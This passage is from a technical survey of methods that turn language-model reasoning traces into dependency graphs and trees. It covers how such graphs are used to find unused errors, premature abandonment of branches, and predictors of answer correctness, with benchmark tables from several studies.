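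CRAFT still did better than voting on 500 problems from each of two collections of competition problems. The table gives accuracy in per cent:

| Model | Method | Omni-MATH | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-nano | Majority vote | 48.8 | 57.6 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | CRAFT | 55.5 | 63.2 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | Majority vote | 55.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | CRAFT | 59.3 | 73.4 |

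Agreement between solutions explains only part of CRAFT's gains. When Ling and colleagues ran CRAFT with one solution instead of five, GPT-5.4-nano's score fell by 6.1 points on Omni-MATH and 2.4 on OlympiadBench, but Gemini's fell by only 0.8 and 1.8. A single solution can't be compared with others, so most of Gemini's gain probably came from rewriting the solution. CRAFT is better suited to producing an answer than to diagnosing an error, because it deletes doubtful steps instead of explaining what is wrong with them.

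### Clustering steps across many traces

To count how many traces contain a step, a program has to recognise the step when it is worded differently. *Reasoning Consensus* (Parulekar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) clusters the steps of 12 traces from four models. A sentence-embedding model represents each step as a list of numbers, so that steps with similar meanings get similar lists. The program groups steps with similar lists, and a language model checks the groups. Human annotators agreed with 83% of the merges they reviewed.

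Wrong merges are especially harmful in mathematics, where "9 eggs are left" and "8 eggs are left" differ by one character but contradict each other. Steps can also use the same kind of reasoning without making the same claim. *Explainable Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) clusters steps from GSM8K, MATH and other datasets, and interprets the clusters as kinds of reasoning, such as evaluating options or drawing a conclusion. Such clusters could help describe how a model works, but they can't show that two traces contain contradictory results.

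Parulekar and colleagues give each cluster c a weight,

W(c) = α(c) × (the average weight of its premises),

where α(c) is the share of traces that contain the step. If the traces support the step with different sets of premises, the formula uses the set with the highest average. A fact with no premises has the weight α(c).

Suppose all 12 traces state the facts of the egg problem, nine calculate 9 eggs and $18, and three calculate 8 eggs and $16. The facts have weight 1 and the 9 has weight 9/12 = 0.75. The $18 depends on the 9 and the price, so its weight is 0.75 × (0.75 + 1)/2 ≈ 0.66. The $16 has a weight of about 0.16, but its weight would be about 0.66 if nine traces made the subtraction error instead of three.

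Parulekar and colleagues tested the method on law, science, medicine, stories and logic, but not on a mathematics benchmark. Its accuracy was 69.4%, about the same as the 69.0% for voting. Eighteen students also looked for the main step behind an answer and the point where two answers diverged. They were right 82% of the time whether they used the graphs or the full traces and vote counts, but the graphs cut their median time per question from 5.1 minutes to 3.4.

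### When the attempts share a mistake

All these methods work best when different attempts make different mistakes. In one of Parulekar and colleagues' legal questions, eight of the 12 traces confused the taxpayer with a relative and gave the wrong answer, so the wrong reasoning had more support than the right one. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) explains that if a model's most likely answer is wrong, additional samples only strengthen the vote for it.

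Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often wrong answers coincide. If a model gives n wrong answers to a problem, and nₐ of them are the particular answer a, the collision index is

C = (the sum of nₐ(nₐ − 1) over all wrong answers a) / (n(n − 1)).

C is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same. If five attempts at the egg problem are wrong, four with the answer $16 and one with $9, then C = (4 × 3)/(5 × 4) = 0.6.

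Althoubi ran Qwen3 models with their reasoning mode on and off, so the weights were the same. With reasoning on, the index rose in all ten comparisons across five benchmarks. On MATH-500, it rose from 0.38 to 0.51 for the 8-billion-parameter model and from 0.30 to 0.49 for the 32-billion-parameter model. It also rose in all nine comparisons with enough data when Althoubi included only problems that both modes got wrong at least twice. This restriction matters because the models got fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, and those problems might have been the ones with a tempting wrong answer.

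If two traces reach the same wrong answer through the same wrong step, comparing their graphs reveals no conflict. DDRG never changed a unanimous answer. Attempts with different wrong answers conflict somewhere, but there may be no correct version of the disputed step among them. Ma and Zhang sampled 16 solutions to each of 150 competition problems from three reasoning models. When the vote was wrong, the sample contained the right answer only 43% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' results for Qwen, 864 of the 1,306 wrong votes came from sets of three attempts with no correct answer, and DDRG corrected only three of those votes.

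Solving a problem in a different way may be more useful than solving it again in the same way. Ma and Zhang asked each model for eight more solutions and changed the voted answer only if at least six of them agreed on a different answer. This corrected very few errors. When the models instead wrote eight programs and a computer ran them, the same rule corrected 2.6 answers per 100 and made no correct answers wrong. Running a program prevents calculation errors, but the program can still follow a wrong plan.

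## Abandoned branches and errors that never reach the answer

A wrong step can explain a wrong answer only if the answer depends on it. In the long traces of reasoning models, many wrong steps belong to work that the model later abandons, so a checker that lists every error will include many that did not affect the answer. The dependency graph can separate these from errors that the answer depends on.

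### Searching backward from the answer

The search works like this:

1. Mark the final answer as used.
2. Mark every premise of a used step as used.
3. Repeat until no new step gets a mark.
4. Call every step without a mark unused.

The used steps are the answer and all its ancestors. The search for them follows each arrow at most once, so it is fast even on a trace with thousands of steps.

With ReasoningFlow's labels, the search should follow "infer" arrows. It should also follow "restate" arrows, because an answer may rest on a repetition of an earlier result. It should ignore arrows that record a plan, a doubt or a correction. In the egg trace that illustrated these labels, where the model first tries to value all 16 eggs, this search marks the false 34, the corrected 32 and the remarks around them as unused.

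An unused step can still be correct, as the 32 is, and it can also have influenced the model. Noticing that some eggs aren't for sale made the model change its plan, although neither later calculation needs that remark as a premise. The search finds the steps that justify the answer but can miss others that led to it.

### Attempts, checks and assumptions

An error calls for different treatment depending on what the model was doing at the time:

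| Part of the trace | Does the answer rest on it? | What to do about an error there |
|---|---|---|
| Abandoned attempt | No | Ignore it when explaining the answer |
| Check of an earlier step | No | See whether it let a wrong result through |
| Assumption made in order to be refuted | Yes, if the refutation supports the answer | Ask whether each step follows from the assumption |

A backward search from the answer can miss faulty checks. Suppose a model calculates 16 − 3 − 4 = 8, repeats the calculation and gets 8 again. The answer depends on the first 8, so the search leaves out the second calculation, though a correct check would have given 9 and exposed the mistake. When an answer is wrong, it is therefore worth following the "verify" arrows forward from the steps the answer used to examine their checks.

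A reasoning model's comments on its own steps are a poor guide to which steps were wrong. Lee and colleagues had Gemini 3 Flash judge the steps in their mathematics and science traces. The judge rated as correct 78.1% of the steps that the reasoning model later approved, 66.2% of those it expressed uncertainty about, and 45.6% of those it rejected. Explicit corrections did help on balance, as the judge rated 64% of the original steps correct and 84% of their replacements.

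A solution can deliberately assume something false in order to derive a contradiction. For example, to prove that no perfect square has the form 4n + 3, where n is an integer, a solution may suppose that m² = 4n + 3 for some integers m and n. Then m² is odd, so m = 2k + 1 for some integer k, and m² = 4(k² + k) + 1. This leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, but 4n + 3 leaves a remainder of 3. The contradiction proves the result, but the proof depends on steps derived from a false assumption, so a checker that tests only whether each step is true would reject it even though it is valid.

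When a solution splits a problem into cases, a refuted case can also look like an abandoned attempt if the graph has no arrow from the refutation to the answer. For example, if a solution shows that x can't be 4 and concludes that x is 6, the refutation of the first case is a premise of the answer. Lee and colleagues found 161 patterns typical of proof by contradiction and 2,514 typical of going through cases in their 1,260 traces, which together covered 41.9% of the pieces labelled as assumptions.

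### Solutions with no unused steps

A related test asks whether a solution contains any unused steps at all. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2026), in *DAG-Math*, write deg(v) for the number of arrows that leave node v. They call a graph logically closed if

deg(v) ≥ 1 for every node v except the final answer.

A graph with a single final answer is closed exactly when the backward search reaches every step. In a closed graph, following arrows forward from any step must lead to a node with no outgoing arrow, because the graph is finite and has no cycles. The answer is the only such node.

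A solution that is logically closed and has the right answer counts as perfect reasoning. The perfect reasoning rate for a problem is

PRR = E[δ_close × δ_final],

where δ_close is 1 if the graph is closed, δ_final is 1 if the answer is right, and each is 0 otherwise. In practice, this is the share of sampled solutions that pass both tests.

In one example, the problem is to count the integers k from −300 to 300 for which the equation 2 log(x − 1) = log k has exactly one real solution x. The logarithms require x > 1 and k > 0. Squaring gives (x − 1)² = k, so x = 1 ± √k, and only 1 + √k is greater than 1. Every k from 1 to 300 therefore works, and the answer is 300. A written solution might also state that the equation has two roots for any k. If it uses this claim, it gets the wrong answer, 0. If it never uses the claim and still reaches 300, its answer is right but its graph is not closed.

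The test covers only the solution that a model presents at the end, so exploration during thinking doesn't count against it. Models write each step in a fixed format with a justification, the numbers of the premises and a conclusion. These are results for two Gemini models on AIME 2025, in per cent. The last column divides the second result by the first:

| Model | Thinking | Right answer | Right answer and closed | Share of right answers that are closed |
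|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 52.4 | 17.0 | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 64.0 | 35.9 | 56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Off | 37.4 | 15.9 | 43 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | On | 49.2 | 24.5 | 50 |

Thinking made the final solutions tidier as well as more accurate, but about half of the right answers still came with unused steps.

Across five models without thinking, accuracy varied widely while the perfect reasoning rate stayed about the same. Zhang, Kuzborskij and colleagues conclude that search raises accuracy and that the models' underlying reasoning ability is similar. The test gives limited support for that conclusion. A correct solution that ends with a check, such as the seven-step egg solution, fails because no later step uses the check. The definition of perfect reasoning also doesn't require the steps to be correct, so a solution that finds x = −5 instead of 5 and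 then states |x| = 5 can pass.

The test is also sensitive to missing premises, since a single missing arrow can make a step look unused. Somewhat reassuringly, a looser version of the score, which tolerates some unused steps, barely changed when other models drew the graphs.

### What became of the wrong steps

Lee and colleagues applied the backward search to wrong steps in full reasoning traces. They started from every answer in a trace, including any that were later replaced. For each step that Gemini 3 Flash judged wrong, they recorded whether the step supported no answer, a right answer or a wrong one. For reasoning models, 79.6% of wrong steps supported no answer, 6.0% supported a right answer and 14.4% supported a wrong one.

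These figures are averages over three reasoning models and two benchmarks. The full results, with two ordinary models for comparison, were:

| Model | Benchmark | Wrong steps | Unused (%) | Fed a right answer (%) | Led to a wrong answer (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | AIME | 123 | 79.7 | 9.8 | 10.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | AIME | 215 | 89.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |
| GPT-oss-120B | AIME | 61 | 63.9 | 3.3 | 32.8 |
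| QwQ-32B | GPQA | 3,398 | 82.8 | 6.0 | 11.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPQA | 2,928 | 86.4 | 5.3 | 8.3 |
| GPT-oss-120B | GPQA | 1,409 | 75.2 | 7.7 | 17.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | AIME | 83 | 33.7 | 3.6 | 62.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | AIME | 200 | 90.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (ordinary) | GPQA | 438 | 39.0 | 23.3 | 37.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 (ordinary) | GPQA | 405 | 28.9 | 11.6 | 59.5 |

About 95% of the reasoning models' wrong steps came from GPQA, which covers science. The mathematical evidence is limited to 399 wrong steps on AIME, but it shows the same pattern. Of those steps, pooled together, 82% were unused, 6% contributed to a right answer and 12% led to a wrong one.

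Ordinary models usually had a smaller share of errors that never reached the answer, as one would expect if they abandon less work. DeepSeek-V3 on AIME is a large exception, which Lee and colleagues don't explain. They attribute some of the correct answers based on wrong premises to GPQA's multiple-choice format, since a flawed argument can still lead to the right option.

When Lee and colleagues reviewed 153 of the judge's error flags, they considered 94 clear errors, 29 partly errors and 30 not errors. If the judge wrongly flags a step that led to a correct answer, that step is counted as an error that contributed to a correct answer, so the 6.0% figure may be too high. They had decided against using process reward models for this task. Between 24% and 51% of the errors one such model reported were in plans or reflections, which make no claim that could be false.

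### Does one wrong step make a solution wrong?

Much work on checking steps assumes that it does. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The Weakest Link Tells It All*, state the rule precisely. Let yₜ be 1 if the first t steps contain an error and 0 if they don't. An error can't disappear when the solution gets longer, so

yₜ₊₁ ≥ yₜ.

The verdict on a solution with T steps is y_T, which is 1 if the solution contains an error anywhere. According to a footnote, the main analysis covers only reasoning without self-correction, but a simple transformation extends the method to traces that backtrack.

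The rule is sensible for short solutions in which nearly every step supports the answer. Applied unchanged to the egg trace, it would count everything from the 34 onward as wrong, including the correct calculation that replaced it. A better rule for long traces is that the argument for an answer is sound if every step the answer depends on is sound. An error in any other step may show that the model struggled, but it isn't a flaw in the argument.

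Even the better rule can't determine whether the answer is right, because an error that the answer depends on can cancel out. For example, a sign error in x = −5 disappears when the next step takes |x| = 5. In Lee and colleagues' reasoning traces, about a third of the wrong steps that led to an answer led to a correct one.

The distinction also affects training. Jia and colleagues train a process reward model without step labels by assuming that a solution with a right final answer contains no errors. If this method were applied to long traces without adjusting for backtracking, every abandoned mistake in a successful trace would train the model to accept a wrong step. The same assumption causes problems when choosing among several attempts, because discarding every trace with an error would throw away many that recovered.

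To explain a wrong answer, a checker should look for native errors among the used steps. The set of sources defined earlier, S(k), is already restricted in this way, because it contains only errors from step k and its ancestors. The first error in the whole trace may not explain the wrong answer, since the model may have fixed it hundreds of steps before the answer.

### Could missing arrows explain the result?

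A long path can easily lose an arrow, which makes an error that reached the answer only through that path look unused. If each arrow has an independent 0.9 chance of appearing in the graph, a path of ten arrows stays intact only 35% of the time. With two separate paths of ten arrows, at least one stays intact 58% of the time. The automatic arrows in ReasoningFlow are far from perfect, so some of the 79.6% must be misclassified.

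Lee and colleagues inspected 30 wrong steps that looked unused, half from AIME and half from GPQA. Twelve were unused because the model had switched to another strategy, ten because it had corrected a recent step, and three because it had rejected an assumption. Two were irrelevant facts. Only the remaining three looked unused because the graph was missing an arrow.

If 10% of the apparently unused errors did reach an answer, the true unused share would be about 72% instead of 79.6%. The sample is small, so the 95% confidence interval for that 10% is wide, from about 2% to 27%. Even at 27%, about 58% of the wrong steps would be unused. The main finding therefore holds if the reviewers noticed the missing arrows, but they may have overlooked some, since a dependency can be hard to spot when the two steps are pages apart.

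As a second test, Lee and colleagues had GPT-5.1 label the pieces and arrows in DeepSeek-R1's AIME traces. The share of unused errors was 89.7%, close to the 89.3% with the Gemini models. But the share that contributed to a right answer rose from 3.7% to 9.2%, and the share that led to a wrong one fell from 7.0% to 1.1%, so the split between these two kinds of error is unreliable for these traces. The agreement on unused errors is also weaker evidence than it looks, because if both sets of labels missed arrows, both would count too many steps as unused.

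### Which branches deserved to be abandoned

An error in an abandoned branch may be harmless, but abandoning the branch may have been a mistake. *SteadyThought* (2026) calls a line of thought promising if it can lead to a correct answer, and contrasts completing it with switching to another. Leaving a branch is justified if it can no longer succeed. Leaving one that still can is premature, and is usually called underthinking.

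Researchers often look for underthinking by counting phrases such as "alternatively" or "let me try another way". In *Know When to Stop* (2026), explicit changes of strategy were 4.1 to 4.3 times as common in incorrect traces as in correct ones. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Yue Wang and colleagues in which incorrect responses had 418% more switches, but also 225% more tokens. That is only about 1.6 times as many switches per token, so length accounts for much of the difference. Hard problems could also cause both the switching and the wrong answers.

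To judge a switch properly, one needs to know what the model left behind. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ARBOR*, worked this out for three tasks in which a program can test whether a branch could still succeed:

- **ZebraLogic** puzzles ask which person lives in which house, and with what attributes, given a set of clues. Each has one solution.
- **The 24 Game** asks for an expression that equals 24 and uses four given numbers once each.
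- **PlanBench** asks for a sequence of actions, such as moving blocks, that reaches a goal.

First, a language model gives each step one of seven operations and extracts its content in a standard form. A program then uses the operations to build a tree:

| Operation | What the step does | What happens to the tree |
|---|---|---|
| DERIVE | Adds a result | A new node appears under the result it depends on |
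| ASSUME | Tries out a hypothesis | A new branch opens at the current point |
| VERIFY | Checks a result | The result's node stores the verdict |
| PRUNE | Rejects a result or hypothesis | Its node and everything below it close |
| CONFIRM | Commits to an answer | The answer's node becomes the committed one |
| RESTATE | Repeats a result | The existing node records the repetition |
| META | Comments without adding content | Nothing changes |

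In a tree, each node has only one parent, so the arrows can't show all the premises of a step. ARBOR compensates by storing the whole state of the solution at each node. In the 24 Game, the state includes the numbers still available, and in ZebraLogic it includes every attribute the model has placed so far. The backward search then follows the tree from the committed answer back to the root.

The program also uses the stored state to test whether a branch could succeed. For ZebraLogic, it compares the state with the puzzle's unique solution. For the 24 Game, it searches for a way to reach 24 with the remaining numbers. For PlanBench, it runs a planner from the current state.

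A model might be asked to make 24 from the numbers 1, 7, 8 and 12. If it starts with 7 × 8 = 56, it is right to abandon that branch, because no arithmetic with 56, 1 and 12 gives 24. Li and colleagues reproduce a trace in which the model considers 12 × 2 and tries to make the 2 from the other numbers, but gives up after a few steps and turns to 12 − 8 = 4. It gave up too early, because 12 × (8 − 7 + 1) = 24. The model could introduce either change with "alternatively", so that word alone doesn't show whether abandoning a branch was justified.

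### How well ARBOR finds the failures

The main study used 11,718 traces from Qwen3-8B. Four language-processing researchers reviewed steps that ARBOR and simpler methods had flagged. Recall here is the share of the steps they confirmed, from any method, that a given method had flagged:

| Failure | Method | Precision (%) | Recall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | ARBOR | 64 | 37 |
| Repetition | Repeated word sequences | 49 | 31 |
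| Repetition | Similar neighbouring passages | 62 | 45 |
| Underthinking | ARBOR | 32 | 71 |
| Underthinking | Cue words for switching | 27 | 62 |
| Continuing after a correct solution | ARBOR | 77 | 87 |
| Continuing after a correct solution | Redundant text after the answer | 11 | 13 |
| Unsupported deduction | ARBOR | 78 | 80 |
| Unsupported deduction | Process reward model | 9 | 9 |
| Unsupported deduction | Low token confidence | 11 | 11 |

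ARBOR's advantage is large for unsupported deductions and for continuing after a correct solution. For underthinking, the reviewers confirmed 14 of ARBOR's 44 decided cases and 12 of 44 for cue words, a difference too small to mean much. The reviewers also found these cases hard to judge because the text rarely showed whether the abandoned branch could still have worked. When they saw ARBOR's record for 11 cases they had left undecided, they settled nine and agreed with the program's verdict on seven of them.

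The program's exact test gives a clearer reason to distrust cue words. About half of the switches that cue words flagged left branches that were already dead (58% in ZebraLogic, 47% in the 24 Game and 51% in PlanBench). Some training and decoding methods discourage models from writing these words, and on these tasks they would suppress justified switches about as often as premature ones.

### Which failures go with wrong answers

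The odds of a wrong answer are the chance of a wrong answer divided by the chance of a right one. Li and colleagues compared the odds for traces with and without each failure, adjusting for length and task. An odds ratio of 2 means that the failure doubles the odds, and a ratio of 1 means no association:

| Failure | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves a branch that could still succeed | 1.07 | 0.95–1.20 |
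| Rejects such a branch for a false reason | 0.87 | 0.76–0.99 |
| Derives something its established results don't permit | 2.90 | 2.35–3.60 |
| Records a false verdict in a check | 1.70 | 1.46–1.96 |
| Commits to an answer that its results or the task contradict | 10.12 | 8.15–12.85 |
| Starts another attempt while holding a correct solution | 0.08 | 0.07–0.10 |

The two extreme values largely follow from the definitions. Committing to a contradicted answer usually means giving a wrong answer. When Li and colleagues counted only commitments that the model later revised, the ratio fell to 2.11. The other value describes traces that start another attempt after finding a correct solution, and most traces that find one end with a correct answer.

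Premature abandonment had no clear association with wrong answers, even among traces for the same problem, where differences in problem difficulty can't affect the result. In that comparison, its ratio was 0.83 (interval 0.69 to 1.02), while the ratio for impermissible derivations rose to 4.57. The comparisons exclude traces that ran out of tokens, but premature abandonment was less common in those traces than in completed ones of similar length.

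One reason is that models often return to branches they abandoned too early. They did so for 71% of these branches in the 24 Game, 43% in ZebraLogic and 22% in PlanBench, and they could also find another route. Leaving a branch early mainly used extra tokens, with a median of 21% of the trace spent outside the branch. Models returned less often to good branches they had rejected, about a fifth of them in the 24 Game and ZebraLogic and only 1.5% in PlanBench.

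Returning to an abandoned branch matters most when the model has already solved the problem. In the 24 Game, 31% of failed traces contained a correct solution at some point, compared with 17% for ZebraLogic and 15% for PlanBench.

ARBOR's trees also support the finding that most errors never reach the answer. Only 6% of impermissible derivations in ZebraLogic, 14% in the 24 Game and 9% in PlanBench lay on the path to the committed answer. Errors on that path, however, did separate wrong answers from right ones:

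| Task | Wrong answers with an impermissible derivation on their path (%) | Right answers with one (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ZebraLogic | 35 | 15 |
| 24 Game | 65 | 1 |
| PlanBench | 79 | 13 |

This is good evidence for judging a solution by the steps that lead to its answer. ZebraLogic's figure for wrong answers is less certain than the others because only 82 of its traces in the main comparison ended in a wrong answer.

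### Why mathematics has no such test

Li and colleagues exclude mathematical proof from ARBOR's scope. A program can't easily read the state of a proof from its text, and there is no clear definition of a branch that could still succeed.

The 24 Game has a clear definition of a dead end because each operation uses up numbers. A bad choice removes possibilities, and a program can try all those that remain. In mathematics, true statements use nothing up, so a solver who has written ten true but useless lines can ignore them, start again and reach the answer. By ARBOR's standard, that branch could still succeed, so leaving it would always be premature. A branch with a false line could also still succeed, because the solver may correct it.

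It is more useful to ask whether the approach would have worked with a reasonable amount of further effort. No general procedure can decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof, let alone whether a particular approach will find one in time. For some problems, though, one can show that a branch was good by finishing it. In the egg trace, the model abandoned its plan to value all 16 eggs. The plan would have worked if the model had then subtracted the value of the eggs Janet uses, although abandoning it wasted only a few lines.

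For harder problems, a researcher can restart a model from the point where it left the branch and measure how often it reaches the right answer. Researchers already use such estimates as labels to train process reward models, but Jia and colleagues object that the estimates depend on the model that writes the continuations and on how one samples from it. If every continuation fails, the approach may not work, or the model may lack the skill to complete it. A continuation that succeeds may have abandoned the branch again, so the researcher also has to check that the model stayed on it.

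## What the shape of the graph predicts

The amount of abandoned work in a trace could help predict whether its answer is right, because a model that keeps giving up on lines of work may be struggling. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) tested this by counting the steps in abandoned branches. Other researchers train small neural networks to predict whether the answer is right from the graph's whole structure.

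### The failed-step fraction

The failed-step fraction is

FSF = (number of failed nodes) / (number of all nodes).

A step counts as "failed" if the model abandons it, even if the step is correct. Suppose a model first calculates what all 16 eggs would sell for, 16 × 2 = 32. It then remarks that Janet doesn't sell them all, finds that 9 are left and answers $18. A graph with nodes for the problem, the 32, the remark, the 9 and the answer has one failed node out of five, the correctly calculated 32, so FSF = 0.2. A trace that goes straight from 16 − 3 − 4 = 8 to 8 × 2 = 16 has an FSF of 0, although its answer is wrong. Feng and colleagues stress in a footnote that every step in a trace can count as successful even when the model that draws the graph has the information that the final answer is wrong.

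Claude 3.7 Sonnet produced the graphs by rewriting each trace as code for Graphviz, a program that draws graphs from text. An arrow is written as a line such as `eggs_left -> answer`. Claude was told to draw an arrow only where a later step uses an earlier one, and to colour successful steps light blue and failed attempts pink. A new attempt had to branch off from the step where it started, not from the failed attempt before it. All the code ran without errors, which shows that Claude can write valid Graphviz code but not that the arrows and colours are right.

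The fraction depends somewhat on the text. Calculating it only requires counting coloured nodes, but Claude has to read an attempt to decide whether the model abandoned it.

### Comparing attempts at the same question

Feng and colleagues sampled 16 traces per question from each of ten reasoning models to keep question difficulty from distorting the result. The questions were 300 problems from US mathematics competitions and the science questions of GPQA-Diamond.

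Let fᵢ be the FSF of trace i, and let cᵢ be 1 if its answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. For each question, they subtracted the model's averages, f̄ and c̄, to get

fᵢ − f̄ and cᵢ − c̄,

and then measured the correlation between these differences across all the traces. If a model's traces average an FSF of 0.4 on a hard question and 0.1 on an easy one, a trace with 0.3 counts as low on the hard question and high on the easy one. Questions that a model always got right or always got wrong carry no information here, so they left these out.

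A lower FSF correlated with correct answers for all ten models, in both mathematics and science. Shorter traces and traces with less checking also tended to be correct, but there were exceptions, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which did better in mathematics when it checked more. The position of the first failed step had little or no correlation with whether the answer was correct.

This seems to conflict with Li and colleagues' finding that leaving a promising branch early has no clear association with wrong answers. But FSF also counts branches that the model was right to leave. A model that starts many hopeless branches and drops them promptly has a high FSF without ever leaving a promising branch early.

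### Choosing traces and deleting failed branches

Feng and colleagues then used FSF to choose among 64 attempts at each problem. On AIME 2025, choosing the attempt with the lowest FSF raised every model's accuracy by roughly 5 to 13% compared with a random choice. It also worked better overall than choosing the shortest trace or the one with the least checking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the weakest of the models at these problems, drew the graphs without seeing the reference answers, so it probably wasn't just recognising correct solutions.

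They call this causal evidence, but choosing a trace doesn't change anything in it. The experiment shows that FSF is a useful predictor, which doesn't make it a cause.

Their second experiment does change the traces. They took 80 wrong traces from DeepSeek-R1 and 160 from GPT-oss-120B, cut each one off just after a failed branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted and with a short summary in its place. The table gives the percentage of continuations that reached the right answer:

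| Model | Failed branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | First | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Last | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-oss-120B | First | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-oss-120B | Last | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. Feng and colleagues conclude that a failed branch continues to bias the model after the model has backtracked.

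Part of the gain might come from bringing the model closer to a fresh start. All the traces had ended in wrong answers, so deleting almost any part of one might help. Deleting an equally long stretch of successful steps would test this, but none of the three versions does so.

Later work supports the idea that failed attempts mislead a model, at least when the attempts are complete solutions. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models one or two wrong solutions to a problem and told them to check these before writing their own. On competition mathematics, most of the open models lost about 10 to 20 points of accuracy. In the 24 Game, the new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong solution the model had seen than solutions written from scratch were. Telling the model that the earlier solution was wrong did not remove the effect.

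Stronger models lost much less accuracy. On ten of the harder AIME 2024 problems, a single wrong solution cut GPT-oss-20B's accuracy from 51.9% to 17.5%, while GPT-5 went from 88.8% to 88.1% and Gemini 3 Pro stayed at 98.8%. Deleting failed branches may therefore improve current models' accuracy only slightly.

### Turning a trace into a tree

FSF reduces the graph to one number. LCoT2Tree, which Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *What Makes a Good Reasoning Chain?*, keeps the whole layout. It builds a tree in five stages:

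1. The model DeepSeek-V3 condenses the trace into a sketch, a numbered list of key steps.
2. A program cuts the trace into "thoughts" at cues such as "wait" and "alternatively".
3. DeepSeek-V3 matches each thought to one or more steps of the sketch.
4. It labels each thought as a continuation, an exploration, a backtrack or a verification.
5. A program adds the thoughts to the tree in order. If a thought belongs to a later step than the one before it, it becomes that thought's child. Otherwise, the program returns to the most recent node one step earlier in the sketch and starts a new branch there.

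For the egg problem, the sketch might have two steps, counting the eggs left and multiplying by the price. A trace that contains both steps and then a recount of the eggs would produce a tree with two branches, one for the solution and one for the recount. Depth in the tree shows how far the solution has got. The tree is not a dependency graph, because an arrow doesn't mean that one thought is a premise of the next.

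Jiang and colleagues predict the outcome with a graph neural network, a network that passes information along the arrows of a graph. Each node starts with a short list of numbers, such as its depth, its number of children and the number of tokens up to that point. In each layer, the network updates node i's list, hᵢ, from the lists of its neighbours:

hᵢ′ = σ(sum over j of αⱼᵢ W hⱼ),

where j runs over node i and the nodes with arrows into it. W is a matrix of learned weights, αⱼᵢ controls how much attention node i pays to node j, and σ is a simple nonlinear function. After two layers, each node's list reflects everything up to two arrows away. The network then averages the lists of all the nodes and turns the result into a probability that the answer is right.

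For each model and benchmark, Jiang and colleagues collected 1,000 right and 1,000 wrong responses, so guessing would be correct half the time. They compared the trees with a simple predictor that knows only the length of the trace. These are the percentages of correct predictions for mathematics and science:

| Model | MATH, length | MATH, tree | GPQA, length | GPQA, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
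| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 74.1 | 80.8 | 67.1 | 70.4 |
| QwQ-32B | 75.8 | 77.6 | 62.1 | 68.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.9 | 80.3 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| Seed-1.5-Thinking-pro | 67.5 | 70.1 | 64.8 | 69.8 |
| Grok-3-mini-beta | 71.3 | 83.2 | 61.5 | 66.8 |

The trees improved prediction in every case, but length alone already provided much of the predictive power. These figures also mix different questions, unlike Feng and colleagues' correlations, so a predictor can score well partly by detecting which questions are hard.

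Choosing among ten attempts at the same problem is a fairer test. On difficult MATH problems, taking the attempt with the best-scoring tree gave DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B 66.0% accuracy, compared with 56.7% for taking the shortest attempt. An ordinary majority vote did better, at 80.4%. Weighting the votes by tree score raised this to 82.5%, but made no difference for QwQ-32B.

### Four patterns in wrong answers

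Jiang and colleagues also looked at which parts of the trees had most influence on predictions of failure. They describe four patterns:

| Pattern | What it looks like |
|---|---|
| Over-branching | Many explorations or checks start from one node |
| Step redundancy | Many thoughts belong to the same step of the sketch |
| Direct reasoning | A straight path runs to a much deeper step with hardly any branching |
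| Skipped thinking | The trace jumps over several steps of the sketch |

The list includes both too much and too little branching, so we cannot assume that a good trace has few branches. Jiang and colleagues counted the patterns in 100 wrong responses. We would also need to know how often a pattern occurs in correct responses to judge how useful it is as a warning. For instance, a correct solution to the egg problem is likely to show direct reasoning.

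They also found traces that had a sound structure but a wrong answer because the model misread the problem or miscalculated. Other traces reached the right answer by guessing or brute force.

### CoT2Graph: dependencies instead of a tree

CoT2Graph, the method of Banfi and colleagues, uses a dependency graph instead of a tree, so a step can have several premises. Their Llama model gives each pair of steps one of five types of arrow or none:

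- **Inference:** the later step follows directly from the earlier one.
- **Background:** the earlier step supplies knowledge or assumptions.
- **Observation:** the later step comments on the earlier one.
- **Meta-reflection:** the later step plans or checks the work.
- **Repetition:** both steps express the same thing.

The model also rates the strength of each arrow from 0 to 10. A program then merges steps linked by repetition. In the seven-step egg solution, steps 3 and 4 would become one node because both give 9 as the number of eggs left. Merging can create a cycle, which dependency graphs normally can't contain. If one step finds the 9, a second checks it and a third restates it, merging the first and third leaves arrows running from the merged node to the check and back.

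The graph neural network receives the position of each node, the number of arrows into and out of it, and the types and strengths of the arrows. It receives none of the text. These are the percentages of traces for which each method correctly predicted whether the answer was right, on GPQA:

| Model that wrote the traces | Length only | LCoT2Tree | CoT2Graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
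| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

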